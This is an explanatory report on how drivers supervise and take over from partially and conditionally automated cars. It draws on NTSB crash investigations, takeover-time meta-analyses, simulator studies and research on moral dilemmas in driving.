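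Ford had weighed the risk of missing hazards against the danger of braking for no reason, and told the investigators that its approach was "consistent with the industry". The NTSB accepted that both crashes were probably beyond what these systems could handle. When Ford built the cars, US test programmes had cars approach a stopped vehicle at no more than 45 mph to test warnings and 25 mph to test automatic emergency braking.

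Ford's explanation covers the braking, but the NTSB also criticised how BlueCruise monitored drivers and controlled speed. It recommended that Ford's new cars detect repeated short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and limit speeding more strictly. It also wants BlueCruise to work only when AEB is on, though this would not have affected these two crashes because neither driver had switched AEB off.

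### Do cars with partial automation crash less?

Two crashes can show how supervision fails, but not how often. To find out whether partial automation makes driving safer overall, researchers compare cars that have it with similar cars that have only crash avoidance systems, such as automatic emergency braking and lane keeping. If the comparison cars had no crash avoidance systems either, researchers would credit partial automation with preventing crashes that automatic emergency braking had prevented.

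Insurance claims give little sign that partial automation helps, although it plausibly could. Adaptive cruise control, one of its components, tends to keep longer gaps than drivers do and reduces tailgating, and lane centring could stop a drift before it becomes dangerous. According to IIHS (2024), the Highway Loss Data Institute found that claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8% lower for Nissan Rogues with collision warning and AEB, with no further reduction from Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Claims for BMWs and Minis were 13% lower with warning and AEB and 25% lower when the cars also had adaptive cruise control, but partial automation again brought no significant further reduction.

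These claims include many minor low-speed collisions, which could hide a benefit on motorways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore examined police-reported crashes of the kinds that partial automation might prevent. She used records from 17 US states for 2013 to 2022 and estimates of how far the cars had travelled. The table compares cars with partial automation to the same models with only crash avoidance systems. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

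| Car and type of crash | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the car ahead | 26% fewer (0% to 45% fewer) | 43% fewer (20% to 59% fewer) |
| Nissan, drifting out of the lane | 25% fewer (0% to 44% fewer) | 31% fewer (7% to 49% fewer) |
| BMW, drifting out of the lane | 11% fewer (32% fewer to 17% more) | No significant difference |

Cicchino could not compare how often BMWs with and without partial automation hit the car ahead, because those with it also had a better version of AEB. For the Nissans, the motorway figures taken alone would suggest that ProPILOT Assist prevents about a quarter of these crashes.

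### The check on slow roads

The results for slow roads undermine that conclusion. Drivers use partial automation mainly on motorways, and below 37 mph Nissan's ProPILOT Assist keeps the car centred in its lane only when it is following another vehicle. If the system were preventing crashes, the reduction in crashes should largely disappear on residential streets, but it was at least as large there. Something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible.

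Headlights may be part of the explanation. IIHS had rated the standard headlights on these Rogues as poor, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones. The difference in lane departure crashes was also greater at night. But other IIHS research found that better-rated headlights reduced single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, whereas Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 43% fewer lane departure crashes on motorways in the dark. Headlights are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, although the estimate is uncertain. More careful drivers may also have been more likely to buy the optional system.

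Cicchino acknowledges that this check is limited because she knew the cars' total mileage but not which roads they were driven on. If owners with ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on motorways, they would have fewer crashes on slow roads because they spent less time there, and the motorway figures would understate the benefit. For example, if they did 20% more of their driving on motorways than other owners, the 26% reduction in crashes into the car ahead would become 38%. The slow-road results are a good reason not to credit ProPILOT Assist with the difference, but they do not prove that it had no effect.

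A moderate effect would also be hard to detect because many owners rarely use these systems. Cicchino cites data from General Motors cars with Super Cruise, a hands-free system. Drivers who used it had it on for an average of 40% of their miles on roads where it was available, and it was never used in 28% of the cars. If a system cut crashes by 25% while it was on, and drivers had it on for 40% of their motorway miles, motorway crashes would fall by only about 10%. The BMW result is consistent with a benefit of that size, but also with an equally large increase in crashes.

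The lack of a clear effect could also mean that longer following gaps and steadier steering prevent some crashes while inattention causes others. In that case, whether the system raises or lowers a driver's risk could depend on how attentive the driver is.

IIHS president David Harkey describes partial automation as "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That is a reasonable way for buyers to think of it until better evidence appears, although partial automation, unlike power windows, can encourage drivers to stop watching the road. The cars in the study were early designs, from model years 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better. Even so, the possible benefit is limited, because the crashes that partial automation might prevent on US interstates made up only 6% of all police-reported crashes in 2021, and automatic emergency braking and lane keeping already prevent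 some of those.

### Carmakers' evidence

Some carmakers say that partial automation does make driving safer. Tesla has published crash rates for driving with Autopilot on and for driving with only its active safety features on. But drivers use such systems mostly on motorways, where crashes are less common. In 2021, interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the US but had only 10% of the crashes, according to figures that Cicchino cites. Compared with all other roads, the crash rate per mile was:

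(10 / 26) / (90 / 74) = 0.32

If drivers used a system only on interstates, it would appear to cut crashes by 68% compared with driving on other roads, even if it had no effect. Goodall (2024) adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of motorway driving and found that the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla reported.

Comparing Teslas only with other Teslas avoids measuring new cars against the much older cars in the national fleet. But the drivers may still differ, and so may the conditions they face within each type of road. For example, drivers tend to use partial automation less on bends, where cars are more likely to run off the road, so more of the difficult miles count as manual driving.

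Two studies of GM's cars matched conditions more closely. Leslie and colleagues (2022) compared cars with and without Super Cruise on motorways and similar roads, and found no meaningful difference in the risk of rear-end or lane departure crashes. LeBlanc and colleagues (2023) found that Cadillac drivers had fewer episodes of hard braking with Super Cruise on than when driving manually in similar conditions. That may reflect smoother driving, but hard braking measures safety less well than crashes do. Neither Ford in the BlueCruise crashes braked before impact, so a count of hard braking would have missed both crashes.

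A carmaker also has to know about its crashes to calculate how often they happen. US carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA if partial automation was on within the previous 30 seconds. Tesla reported 2,439 incidents between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. The difference is weak evidence about which cars are safer, because Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data its cars transmitted, whereas Ford's cars did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later when the NTSB contacted it.

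The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably misses many crashes. Ford's billion hands-free miles would therefore be evidence of safety only with an equally complete count of the crashes during them.

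## How well do drivers take back control?

Drivers usually start to brake or steer within about three seconds of a takeover request, but fast responses are often rough, and safety depends more on the slowest drivers than on the average. If the car fails without an alert, some drivers do nothing even while looking at the hazard. Drivers also take over without a request, and there seem to be no measurements of how often this prevents or causes a crash on real roads.

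### After a takeover request

Under conditional automation, the driver may be watching a film when the car issues a takeover request. Taking over then involves four steps:

1. The driver notices the chime, vibration or message.
2. The driver looks at the road and works out what is happening.
3. The driver decides whether to brake, steer or simply keep to the lane.
4. The driver's hands return to the wheel and a foot to the pedals, and the driver acts.

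Takeover time runs from the request to take back control to the driver's first steering or braking. In many experiments, timing ends when the steering wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved 10% of its travel, so the danger may be far from over at that point.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry. The table shows how much the average takeover time changed when researchers varied one factor within the same study.

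| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long warning instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed before the request | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic on the road | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Looking at a task without holding anything | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
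| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. Holding a device slows drivers more than four times as much as looking at a fixed screen, probably because moving their hands back to the wheel takes longer than understanding the alert. Age had no clear effect, and older drivers' greater caution may make up for their slower reactions.

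Real takeovers may well be slower than these averages. Most of the studies tested each person several times, and people got about a second faster after the first takeover. Averages also leave out anyone who never responded. On the other hand, nearly all the experiments used simulators, where drivers are in no danger and may not hurry.

### Why the slowest drivers matter most

The drivers most likely to crash are those who respond much later than average. Suppose takeover times average 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 0.7% of drivers would then need more than seven seconds, a common warning time in experiments.

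If all these drivers were holding a phone, their average takeover time would rise by 1.33 seconds, or about half, to about 4 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of takeover times grows with the average. If the standard deviation rose in proportion, about 6.5% of drivers would need more than seven seconds and run out of time, nine times the original share.

On real roads, the worst takeovers could be worse than this curve shows, because some drivers are asleep or drunk. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their averages to decide how much warning is safe.

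### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Drivers respond faster when they have less time. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Eriksson and Stanton that gives average takeover times for four common warning times. The last column of the table shows how hard a driver travelling at 100 km/h would then have to brake to stop for a stationary obstacle. This deceleration is the car's speed divided by twice the time left.

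| Warning | Average takeover time | Time left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 1.86 seconds | 7.5 m/s² |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 1.95 seconds | 7.1 m/s² |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 3.31 seconds | 4.2 m/s² |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | 3.96 seconds | 3.5 m/s² |

Drivers with three seconds' warning took over almost two seconds sooner than those with seven, but they would have to brake more than twice as hard. Braking that hard is close to the limit for a car on a dry road, and a driver behind may not be able to stop in time.

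Drivers with time to spare tend to check the mirrors and settle into a driving position before they take over. In an emergency they skip these steps, and several experiments have found that they respond quickly but brake or steer sharply. A short takeover time may therefore reflect an emergency rather than a skilled driver.

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) measured how traffic and a second task affect the quality of a takeover. Their 57 participants travelled along a simulated motorway at 100 km/h while doing a memory task. Seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash site, it beeped and displayed a request to take over. Participants then had to pull out, pass the crash and return to their lane.

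In denser traffic, participants braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. A harder memory task also brought them closer to a collision, without significantly changing how hard they braked or steered. They felt more at risk with the harder task but did not ask for significantly more time, so drivers may misjudge how much warning they need when their minds are busy.

Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict the driver's takeover time and add a buffer for the manoeuvre. Takeovers in their experiment were safest and most comfortable with a buffer of about 5 to 6 seconds. This makes the total warning time roughly 8 to 9 seconds, including the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds to take over.

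The evidence for that buffer is weaker than it looks. The warning was always seven seconds, so only drivers who responded within one or two seconds had five to six seconds left. They may have done better because they were more alert or the situation was easier. With a longer warning, drivers may also see no reason for the request and assume it is a false alarm.

### When the car fails silently

In a silent failure, the car gives no alert, so the driver has to realise from the road alone that it is not going to act. Victor and colleagues (2018), most of them at Volvo Cars, found that some drivers fail to realise this even when looking at the hazard.

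In a series of experiments, 106 Volvo employees supervised a Volvo that drove itself round a test track behind another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds away. In the first experiment, the Volvo braked by itself. Only one of the 30 drivers steered before the car braked, and one was asleep.

In the other two experiments, the Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. The system reminded these drivers to watch the road if they looked away for too long. Sixteen had read a short manual, and five of them hit the object. The other 60 had received half an hour of training, which explained that the car did not detect objects on the road, and 16 of them hit it.

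Half of the trained drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of these 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to, so holding the wheel did not appear to help.

The five drivers who crashed in the second experiment kept their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. But attention still mattered. In the third experiment, the published percentages imply that 6 of the 9 drivers who looked away at some point in the last five seconds crashed, compared with 10 of the 51 who kept watching.

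Victor and colleagues attribute many of the crashes to what drivers expected the car to do. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, while those who avoided the object rated it at 3.8. Many of those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the object, or had realised too late that it would not. With three seconds available, even a short wait to see whether the car will act can use up all the time for braking. An attention reminder cannot detect this problem, because the driver is watching the road.

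The drivers rated their trust after the event, so some may have used trust to explain a mistake they had just made. They also knew they were on a test track. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment had deliberately left the car to deal with it, which they might not have done with a real obstacle on a public road. But half an hour is very little time to build trust, and an owner may drive for months without seeing the system fail.

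*The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator experiment in which a car with conditional automation followed another vehicle at a safe distance, then started to tailgate it at an unpredictable moment. When the gap became dangerous, the screen displayed an instruction to brake in half of the drives and nothing in the others.

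UC Davis' project summary, *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*, reports that drivers had a 6% chance of a collision when warned and up to 52% when not. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, drivers took over only 0.58 seconds faster on average with a takeover request than without one. The much larger difference in collisions suggests that alerts mainly help drivers who would otherwise respond far too late or not at all, and average takeover times largely miss these drivers.

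The 52% may understate the danger of a first silent failure. Each participant experienced the same kind of failure in four short drives and had practised responding to a takeover request beforehand. Trust fell significantly over the session, which should also have made people more watchful. A driver using conditional automation on a real road might have no reason to be watching when the system fails.

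### How a driver overrides the car

Drivers can also take control when the car is working normally and has not asked for help. How an override works depends on which control the driver uses:

- Pressing the brake usually switches off the car's control of its speed.
- Turning the wheel overrides the steering once the car registers the input as deliberate.
- Pressing the accelerator suspends the car's speed control in some models and switches the system off in others.
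- Pressing a cancel button or stalk switches the system off without any change in steering or braking by the driver.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers in 99 car models. When drivers braked or steered, they started before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases, typically by less than a tenth of a second. The driver and the system can therefore briefly act on the car at the same time.

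Cars differ in how easily drivers can override the automated steering, partly because a turn of the wheel can be deliberate or accidental. A hand resting on the wheel may turn it slightly. If the automated steering gives way too easily, the driver may switch it off without meaning to, but if it resists too much, the driver has to fight it in an emergency. In their first experiment, Victor and colleagues told drivers to keep their hands off the wheel to avoid accidental steering.

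Pressing the accelerator is especially ambiguous. Someone joining a motorway may want a few seconds of extra speed and then expect the system to resume control, while someone else may want to drive manually from then on. Designing the system to resume or to stay off can work, but a driver used to one may wrongly expect it in a car that does the other. For example, a driver may lift off the accelerator and expect the car to slow for traffic when the system is off.

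### The Texas crash

A driver can completely override such a system, as a crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 shows. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), describes a Tesla Model 3 with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" engaged on a residential street with a 30 mph limit. The street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right. The driver pressed the accelerator all the way down, and the car went straight through the junction and into a family's home at more than 70 mph. A woman inside died, and the driver had minor injuries.

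Fortune (2026) reports that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. This is compatible with the NTSB's account, in which he engaged the system and then overrode it with the pedal. A record that shows only whether automation was on could therefore be misleading about what was controlling the car's speed.

Why he pressed the pedal is less clear. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, he said he had passed out, but his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The article's summary says the NTSB blamed the driver, not the software, but the preliminary report does not go that far, and the NTSB is still investigating the probable cause.

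How to prevent a driver from pressing the accelerator depends on why they do it. If the driver is impatient with the car, it might help to restrict how far the accelerator can take it above the speed limit. If the driver is unconscious, the car needs to detect that and stop. Drivers can also press the accelerator by mistake. In Victor and colleagues' first experiment, the driver who had fallen asleep pressed it when asked to press the brake.

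A car that ignored the accelerator altogether would create a different danger, because a driver may need full power to get out of the way of a lorry. But if the car detects that the road ends ahead, that is some evidence that a full press is a mistake, especially at more than twice the speed limit.

### Do overrides on real roads help?

Most overrides are unlike the one in Texas. In Wang and Zhou's recordings, about 60% of takeovers came before a turn, a lane change or a stop at a traffic light or sign. The driver was usually doing something the system could not do or had not planned to do. Counting every takeover as a correction would greatly exaggerate how often these systems make mistakes.

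Wang and Zhou set these cases aside and studied 6,206 takeovers in which the driver simply kept to the lane or followed another vehicle. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of those 2,031 takeovers, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than at any time in the five seconds before.

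This may look as if drivers usually made things worse, but even a successful override can produce the same pattern. If s is the gap, c the closing speed and b how much harder the driver's car is braking than the one ahead, then:

change in time to collision per second = −1 + (s × b) / c²

Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another vehicle and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. The driver starts braking at 2.5 m/s², while the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed. The time to collision falls to 2.8 seconds over the first 1.2 seconds or so, because the gap is shrinking proportionally faster than the closing speed, and then starts to rise. After 4 seconds the car stops closing, 10 metres behind the other vehicle. In the recordings with braking, the average time to collision was also lowest about 1.2 seconds after the takeover.

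There is some evidence that drivers take over for good reasons. Wang and Zhou used drivers' braking after a takeover to build a model of how a person would normally respond to a vehicle ahead:

braking = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^−0.22 × (c / s)

Here v is the car's speed in metres per second. At 25 metres per second, with a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the model gives braking of about 2.7 m/s², ignoring a short delay. Wang and Zhou then applied the model to the moments before a takeover to see whether the assisted car was closing in faster than a human driver would have allowed.

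For every 0.01 per second by which c / s exceeded the model's prediction, the odds that the driver would take over in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%. But the model added little to predictions based on the car's speed and closing speed, so this result doesn't show that drivers can reliably tell when the car is about to fail.

Overrides are most likely to have helped where the car may not have registered the vehicle ahead. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers, and in 323 of them the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of these, the vehicle was visible on video but missing, late or wrong in the recorded sensor data. But the recordings do not show what the carmaker's own software had detected, so the car might still have braked by itself.

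Wang and Zhou cannot tell what would have happened if the system had stayed on, so their data do not show how often drivers were right to override it. Whether overriding helps depends on that share. To estimate it, researchers could replay each scene in a simulator with the carmaker's software still in control. They would also need a more typical group of drivers, because many of these recordings came from volunteers who had fitted their cars with an open-source driver assistance system.

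### Following or rejecting the car's suggestion

A car can also suggest an action and leave the choice to the driver. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, a study presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, measured how well people make this choice. They first asked 315 people to rate the possible outcomes from −10 to 10. When another vehicle might be about to cross the car's path, the average ratings were:

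- 5.57 for avoiding it when necessary
- 0.25 for avoiding it unnecessarily
- 2.77 for carrying on when it was safe
- −3.96 for carrying on when it was not

The model combines these ratings with p, the chance that the car's suggestion is right:

value of a choice = p × (rating if the suggestion is right) + (1 − p) × (rating if it is wrong)

The optimal perceived gain is the total value of the best available choices, and the actual achieved gain is the total value of the choices a person makes. The table gives the value of each choice for two levels of accuracy.

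| Car suggests | Driver's choice | Car right 60% of the time | Car right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Avoid | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Avoid | Carry on | −1.3 | −3.3 |
| Carry on | Avoid | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Carry on | Carry on | 0.1 | 2.1 |

A driver should always follow a suggestion to avoid the other vehicle. With these ratings, a driver should follow a suggestion to carry on only if the car is right more than about 79% of the time. Balanced reliance can therefore mean trusting a car's warnings but not the same car's suggestions to carry on.

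Zhang and colleagues tested 54 people with no time limit, using simulated cars that were right 60%, 90% or 99% of the time. Participants chose by pressing a key, and the situations also included overtaking and picking a route. On average, they fell 15.4% short of the optimal gain. Another 54 people, using a car described as 90% accurate, fell short by 24.4% with 2.5 seconds to decide, 38.4% with 1.5 seconds and 48.8% with half a second.

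Under time pressure, people followed the car more often in the collision task and made more cautious choices in the other two. Zhang and colleagues see both changes as irrational, but under their own formula, always following the car gives the optimal gain if it is right 90% of the time. They also write that each suggestion in the timed experiment had one correct and one incorrect outcome. If half of the suggestions were wrong, participants did badly partly because they believed what the researchers had told them.

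The ratings are also an imperfect guide to safety. The published table gives a small gain (0.55) for overtaking when the car has correctly advised against it, and a loss (−2.74) for staying behind when overtaking is safe. Either the table contains a labelling error or people were rating something other than danger. The study is therefore better evidence that rushed choices differ from considered ones than that rushed choices are half as good.

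In a small follow-up with eight people, participants achieved 79% of the optimal gain when the system beeped only in situations where drivers tended to choose badly, 40.5% when it beeped every time, and 29% when it never beeped. The sample was too small to show that selective beeping works, but some participants said that constant beeping made them indifferent to it.

With no time limit, participants took about 3.5 seconds to choose between two options and press a key. Drivers in takeover experiments take less time than that, on average, to notice the alert, look up, decide and start moving the wheel or pedals.

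## Can a driver make an ethical judgement in the time available?

In the last two or three seconds before a crash, a driver has little chance of making an ethical judgement. In one simulator study, more than a third of drivers who had two seconds to react hit a group of five pedestrians, although the way round them was clear. Drivers have far more time for everyday choices about speed and distance, which determine how much they endanger other people. Carmakers, lawmakers and owners can also settle some moral questions before a journey starts.

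### Dilemmas and everyday choices

In a moral dilemma in driving, someone will be hurt whatever the driver does, and the driver can only choose who. The Philadelphia crash came close to being one, because swerving to avoid the people in the stopped cars might have endangered those in a passing car.

Researchers usually classify people's answers to such dilemmas by two moral theories. A utilitarian choice causes the least total harm, for example by hitting one person to avoid five. A deontological choice follows a duty, such as the duty not to kill an innocent person, even if more people die as a result.

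Drivers make everyday choices about how fast to pass a school and how much room to leave a cyclist. Usually nobody gets hurt, but each choice raises or lowers the risk to other people.

A driver's moral judgement helps only if it is better than the rule the car follows and the driver can act on it in time.

### Who would take over?

Ju and Kim (2024), in *Willingness to take responsibility*, asked 500 South Korean students to imagine a car with conditional automation approaching a fork at 100 km/h. One road led off a cliff, and a group of pedestrians blocked the other. The car could not stop in time. Half the students watched a video of the drive and half read a description. All of them could leave the decision to the car, or take over and choose either road.

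When the car was heading for the cliff, 88.2% said they would take over. Many of them did not want a different outcome. Among the students who chose to go off the cliff and spare the pedestrians, 77.4% would take over and steer off it themselves. When the car was heading for the pedestrians, 59.4% of all students would take over, but only 34.3% of those who agreed with the car's choice. These percentages imply the following numbers:

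| Student's choice | Car heading for the cliff | Car heading for the pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the car | 59 | 203 |
| Take over and keep to the car's road | 202 | 106 |
| Take over and switch roads | 239 | 191 |

These overrides could help or harm the pedestrians, depending on where the car was heading. If it was heading for the cliff, the pedestrians would be safe unless the driver intervened, but 48% of the students would override the car and hit them. If it was heading for the pedestrians, 38% would override it and avoid them.

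The same lives were at stake in both cases, but 239 students said they would hit the pedestrians in the first and 309 in the second, so at least 70 changed their answer. The car's plan may have influenced them, or the order of the questions may have, since everyone answered the cliff question first.

### Ethics or self-protection?

The 239 students who would steer away from the cliff chose to protect themselves. Both moral theories count against that choice, because more people die and the driver actively steers into people the car would otherwise have missed. A driver may have no duty to die for strangers, but it does not obviously follow that killing them is acceptable.

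Self-preservation cannot easily explain why 202 students would take over and still go off the cliff. They may want to make such a decision themselves, or hope to find a way out at the last moment. Ju and Kim attribute the high takeover rate to self-preservation, but they did not ask the students for their reasons.

When the car was going to hit the pedestrians, two-thirds of the students who agreed with that choice would let the car carry it out. Ju and Kim think these students wanted to avoid responsibility. An experiment with 15 people, described in Pucci and Gagliardi's review of 29 papers, *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (2025), supports this reading. The participants faced crash dilemmas both as drivers and as passengers of a self-driving car, and felt more distressed and more responsible as drivers. In normal traffic, however, they found it unpleasant to be a passenger.

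Ju and Kim suggest telling drivers what the car is about to do when they are in danger, and withholding this information when they are safe, so that they do not leave the decision to the car. This might make more drivers take over, but it would undermine ethical oversight, because a driver who does not know that the car is about to hit someone has no reason to stop it.

### Do people drive the way they answer?

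The students had no time limit and did not have to take control of anything. About 29% had no driving licence. Their answers were also inconsistent. On the first question, 52% chose to go off the cliff, but 70% of the same students said that if they bought a self-driving car, they would want it to always put the driver's safety first.

Virtual reality is closer to real action than a survey is, and the results sometimes differ greatly. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save five people is to push someone off a bridge. In one experiment that Pucci and Gagliardi review, 20% said they would push, but 70% did so in virtual reality. For driving dilemmas, another study found little difference between the choices people made in text and in virtual reality.

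Willingness to die for others is especially hard to predict. In one virtual driving study, 70% of choices favoured self-sacrifice when it would save five to seven pedestrians. In the experiment with 15 people, nobody chose self-sacrifice. Nobody dies in a virtual crash, so even the more realistic method cannot show what people would do if their own lives were at stake.

### Two seconds to choose

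Under time pressure, drivers may not act as they would prefer to. Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, cite a 2019 study by Pradhan and colleagues in which 68.75% of survey answers were utilitarian, compared with 43.75% of choices in a simulator. Their own experiment tested whether drivers choose differently when they have more time to take in the scene.

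Thirty-one students drove a simulated car at about 35 mph towards a bus and a truck in the oncoming lane. The two vehicles came into view 4, 5 or 7 seconds away. When they were 2 seconds away, the one behind pulled out into the student's lane. A choice counted as utilitarian if it spared the bus, which would carry more people. The table shows how often students made that choice.

| Time in view | Truck pulls out: going straight or right spares the bus | Bus pulls out: going left spares the bus |
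|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 65% | 23% |
| 5 seconds | 84% | 65% |
| 7 seconds | 90% | 32% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that drivers with more time make more utilitarian choices. The first column fits that conclusion, but in the second the figure drops sharply between 5 and 7 seconds. The layout of the road mattered at least as much as the time. Students swerved right about twice as often as left, whichever vehicle pulled out. When the truck pulled out, freezing and hitting it also counted as a utilitarian choice. Many of these apparently ethical choices may therefore have been habit or a failure to react.

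The students could not brake, although most drivers would try that first. They also saw no passengers on the bus and may not have thought of it as full of people. Wang and colleagues did not ask which outcome the students preferred, so the experiment cannot show how often time pressure made them act against their own values.

A simulator study of 32 drivers from 2020, which Pucci and Gagliardi also review, separates moral choice from driving ability more clearly. Samuel and colleagues gave drivers 2 seconds, in poor visibility, to avoid five pedestrians. When one pedestrian stood on the other side, 43% steered away from the five, compared with 62.5% when the other side was empty. Steering away in the second case would have hurt nobody, so the drivers who still hit the five faced no dilemma and had failed to see the gap or to steer in time. Eye tracking showed that drivers looked less to the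 left and right at the critical moment. The 43% is therefore a poor measure of how many drivers thought that five lives mattered more than one.

*Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* compares the choices people made in 1 second and in 4 seconds. With 4 seconds, people were more reluctant to change lanes, even when staying in lane caused more harm, so slightly more time did not simply make them more utilitarian. Pucci and Gagliardi report that choices were also more consistent with 4 seconds.

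A driver who has been watching a film may have no time for even a quick ethical judgement after a takeover request, because most drivers take longer than a second to start responding. Psychologists often explain moral choices by contrasting fast, emotional thinking with slow, deliberate thinking, but even the "fast" condition in such experiments typically allows 8 to 10 seconds.

### The choices drivers do have time for

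A driver who is late for work can think for several minutes about whether to speed. Veljko Dubljević, a philosopher at North Carolina State University, points out that accidents often begin with small decisions such as driving five miles an hour over the limit or rolling through a stop sign (NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*).

Suppose a child steps out 32 metres ahead of a car. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes hard, at 7.5 m/s², can just stop from 30 mph. From 35 mph, the same driver hits the child at about 24 mph. The driver has the same aim and responds the same way in both cases, so the morally important choice was the speed, which the driver chose before the child appeared.

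Everyday choices also put unequal risks on different people. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, measure risk as the chance of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. They estimate harm to a person partly from this quantity:

effective collision speed = closing speed × (other party's mass) / (combined mass)

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist is riding at 20 km/h and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The collision changes the cyclist's speed by about 28 km/h and that of the people in the car by less than 2 km/h. When a driver passes too close to save a few seconds, the cyclist therefore bears nearly all the risk.

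### How people judge ordinary driving

In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) asked 274 people with advanced degrees in philosophy to judge short stories about everyday driving. In one, a parent is driving a child to school when the traffic light turns yellow. The researchers varied whether the parent was caring or abusive, stopped or accelerated, and arrived safely or had a minor accident. The philosophers rated what the parent did from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable).

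All three factors mattered. A caring parent who stopped scored 7.8 on average, and an abusive parent who accelerated scored 2.9. A caring parent who accelerated and an abusive parent who stopped scored almost the same, at 4.6 and 4.7. Philosophers who favoured different moral theories did not differ significantly in how they weighed the three factors, which suggests people can agree on everyday cases even if they disagree about theory.

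That agreement is weaker than it appears. The study's other story, about taking a cat to the vet, explained almost none of the variation in ratings. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) showed similar stories to 457 ethicists in a follow-up, *Goodness behind a wheel*. Those who watched videos rated obeying traffic rules 1.7 points higher than breaking them, but those who read the stories rated it 1.4 points lower. The researchers have no convincing explanation for the reversal.

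The driver's character had the largest effect in the follow-up, both for the ethicists and for 146 students who watched the scenes on a 360-degree screen. It is natural to judge a person by their character, but this gives a driver little help in deciding whether to stop at a yellow light. Both studies also asked observers to judge after they knew the outcome, whereas a driver has to choose before knowing whether there will be an accident.

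### When a person and a machine make the same choice

People are more willing to accept a fatal choice from a person than from a machine. Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, asked 254 people in China about a car that could stay in its lane and hit two pedestrians or swerve and hit one. The human driver and the AI were described as equally skilled. Participants rated how acceptable the decision-maker was on a five-point scale, before and after learning the outcome. On average, a human who swerved scored 4.0 and an AI that swerved scored 2.9. A human who stayed in the lane scored 3.0 and an AI that did so scored 2.4.

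In a second experiment, with 269 participants, the car could save the two pedestrians only by going off a cliff and killing its driver. The average rating for a human driver who did this was again 4.0. When the human stayed in the lane and survived, the rating fell from 4.0 before participants knew the outcome to 2.9 once they knew it. The AI's rating for staying in the lane was then almost the same, at 2.8.

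The large gap therefore appeared when the driver died. This is probably because the two choices differ morally, even though the car follows the same path. A person who drives off the cliff gives up their own life, whereas an AI that does so takes someone else's. This difference could justify some reluctance to let machines sacrifice their passengers, but it does not explain the first experiment, in which people still preferred the human even though the driver was safe.

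These ratings measure what people find acceptable and do not show that a human would choose better. The participants also judged drivers who had managed to carry out their decision.

### Deciding before the journey

The alternative to judgement in the last seconds is to choose a rule in advance. Carmakers can build the rule into the car, governments can impose it on everyone, or owners can select it as a setting. Speed limits already do this in part, since they are a collective decision about how much risk drivers may impose to save time.

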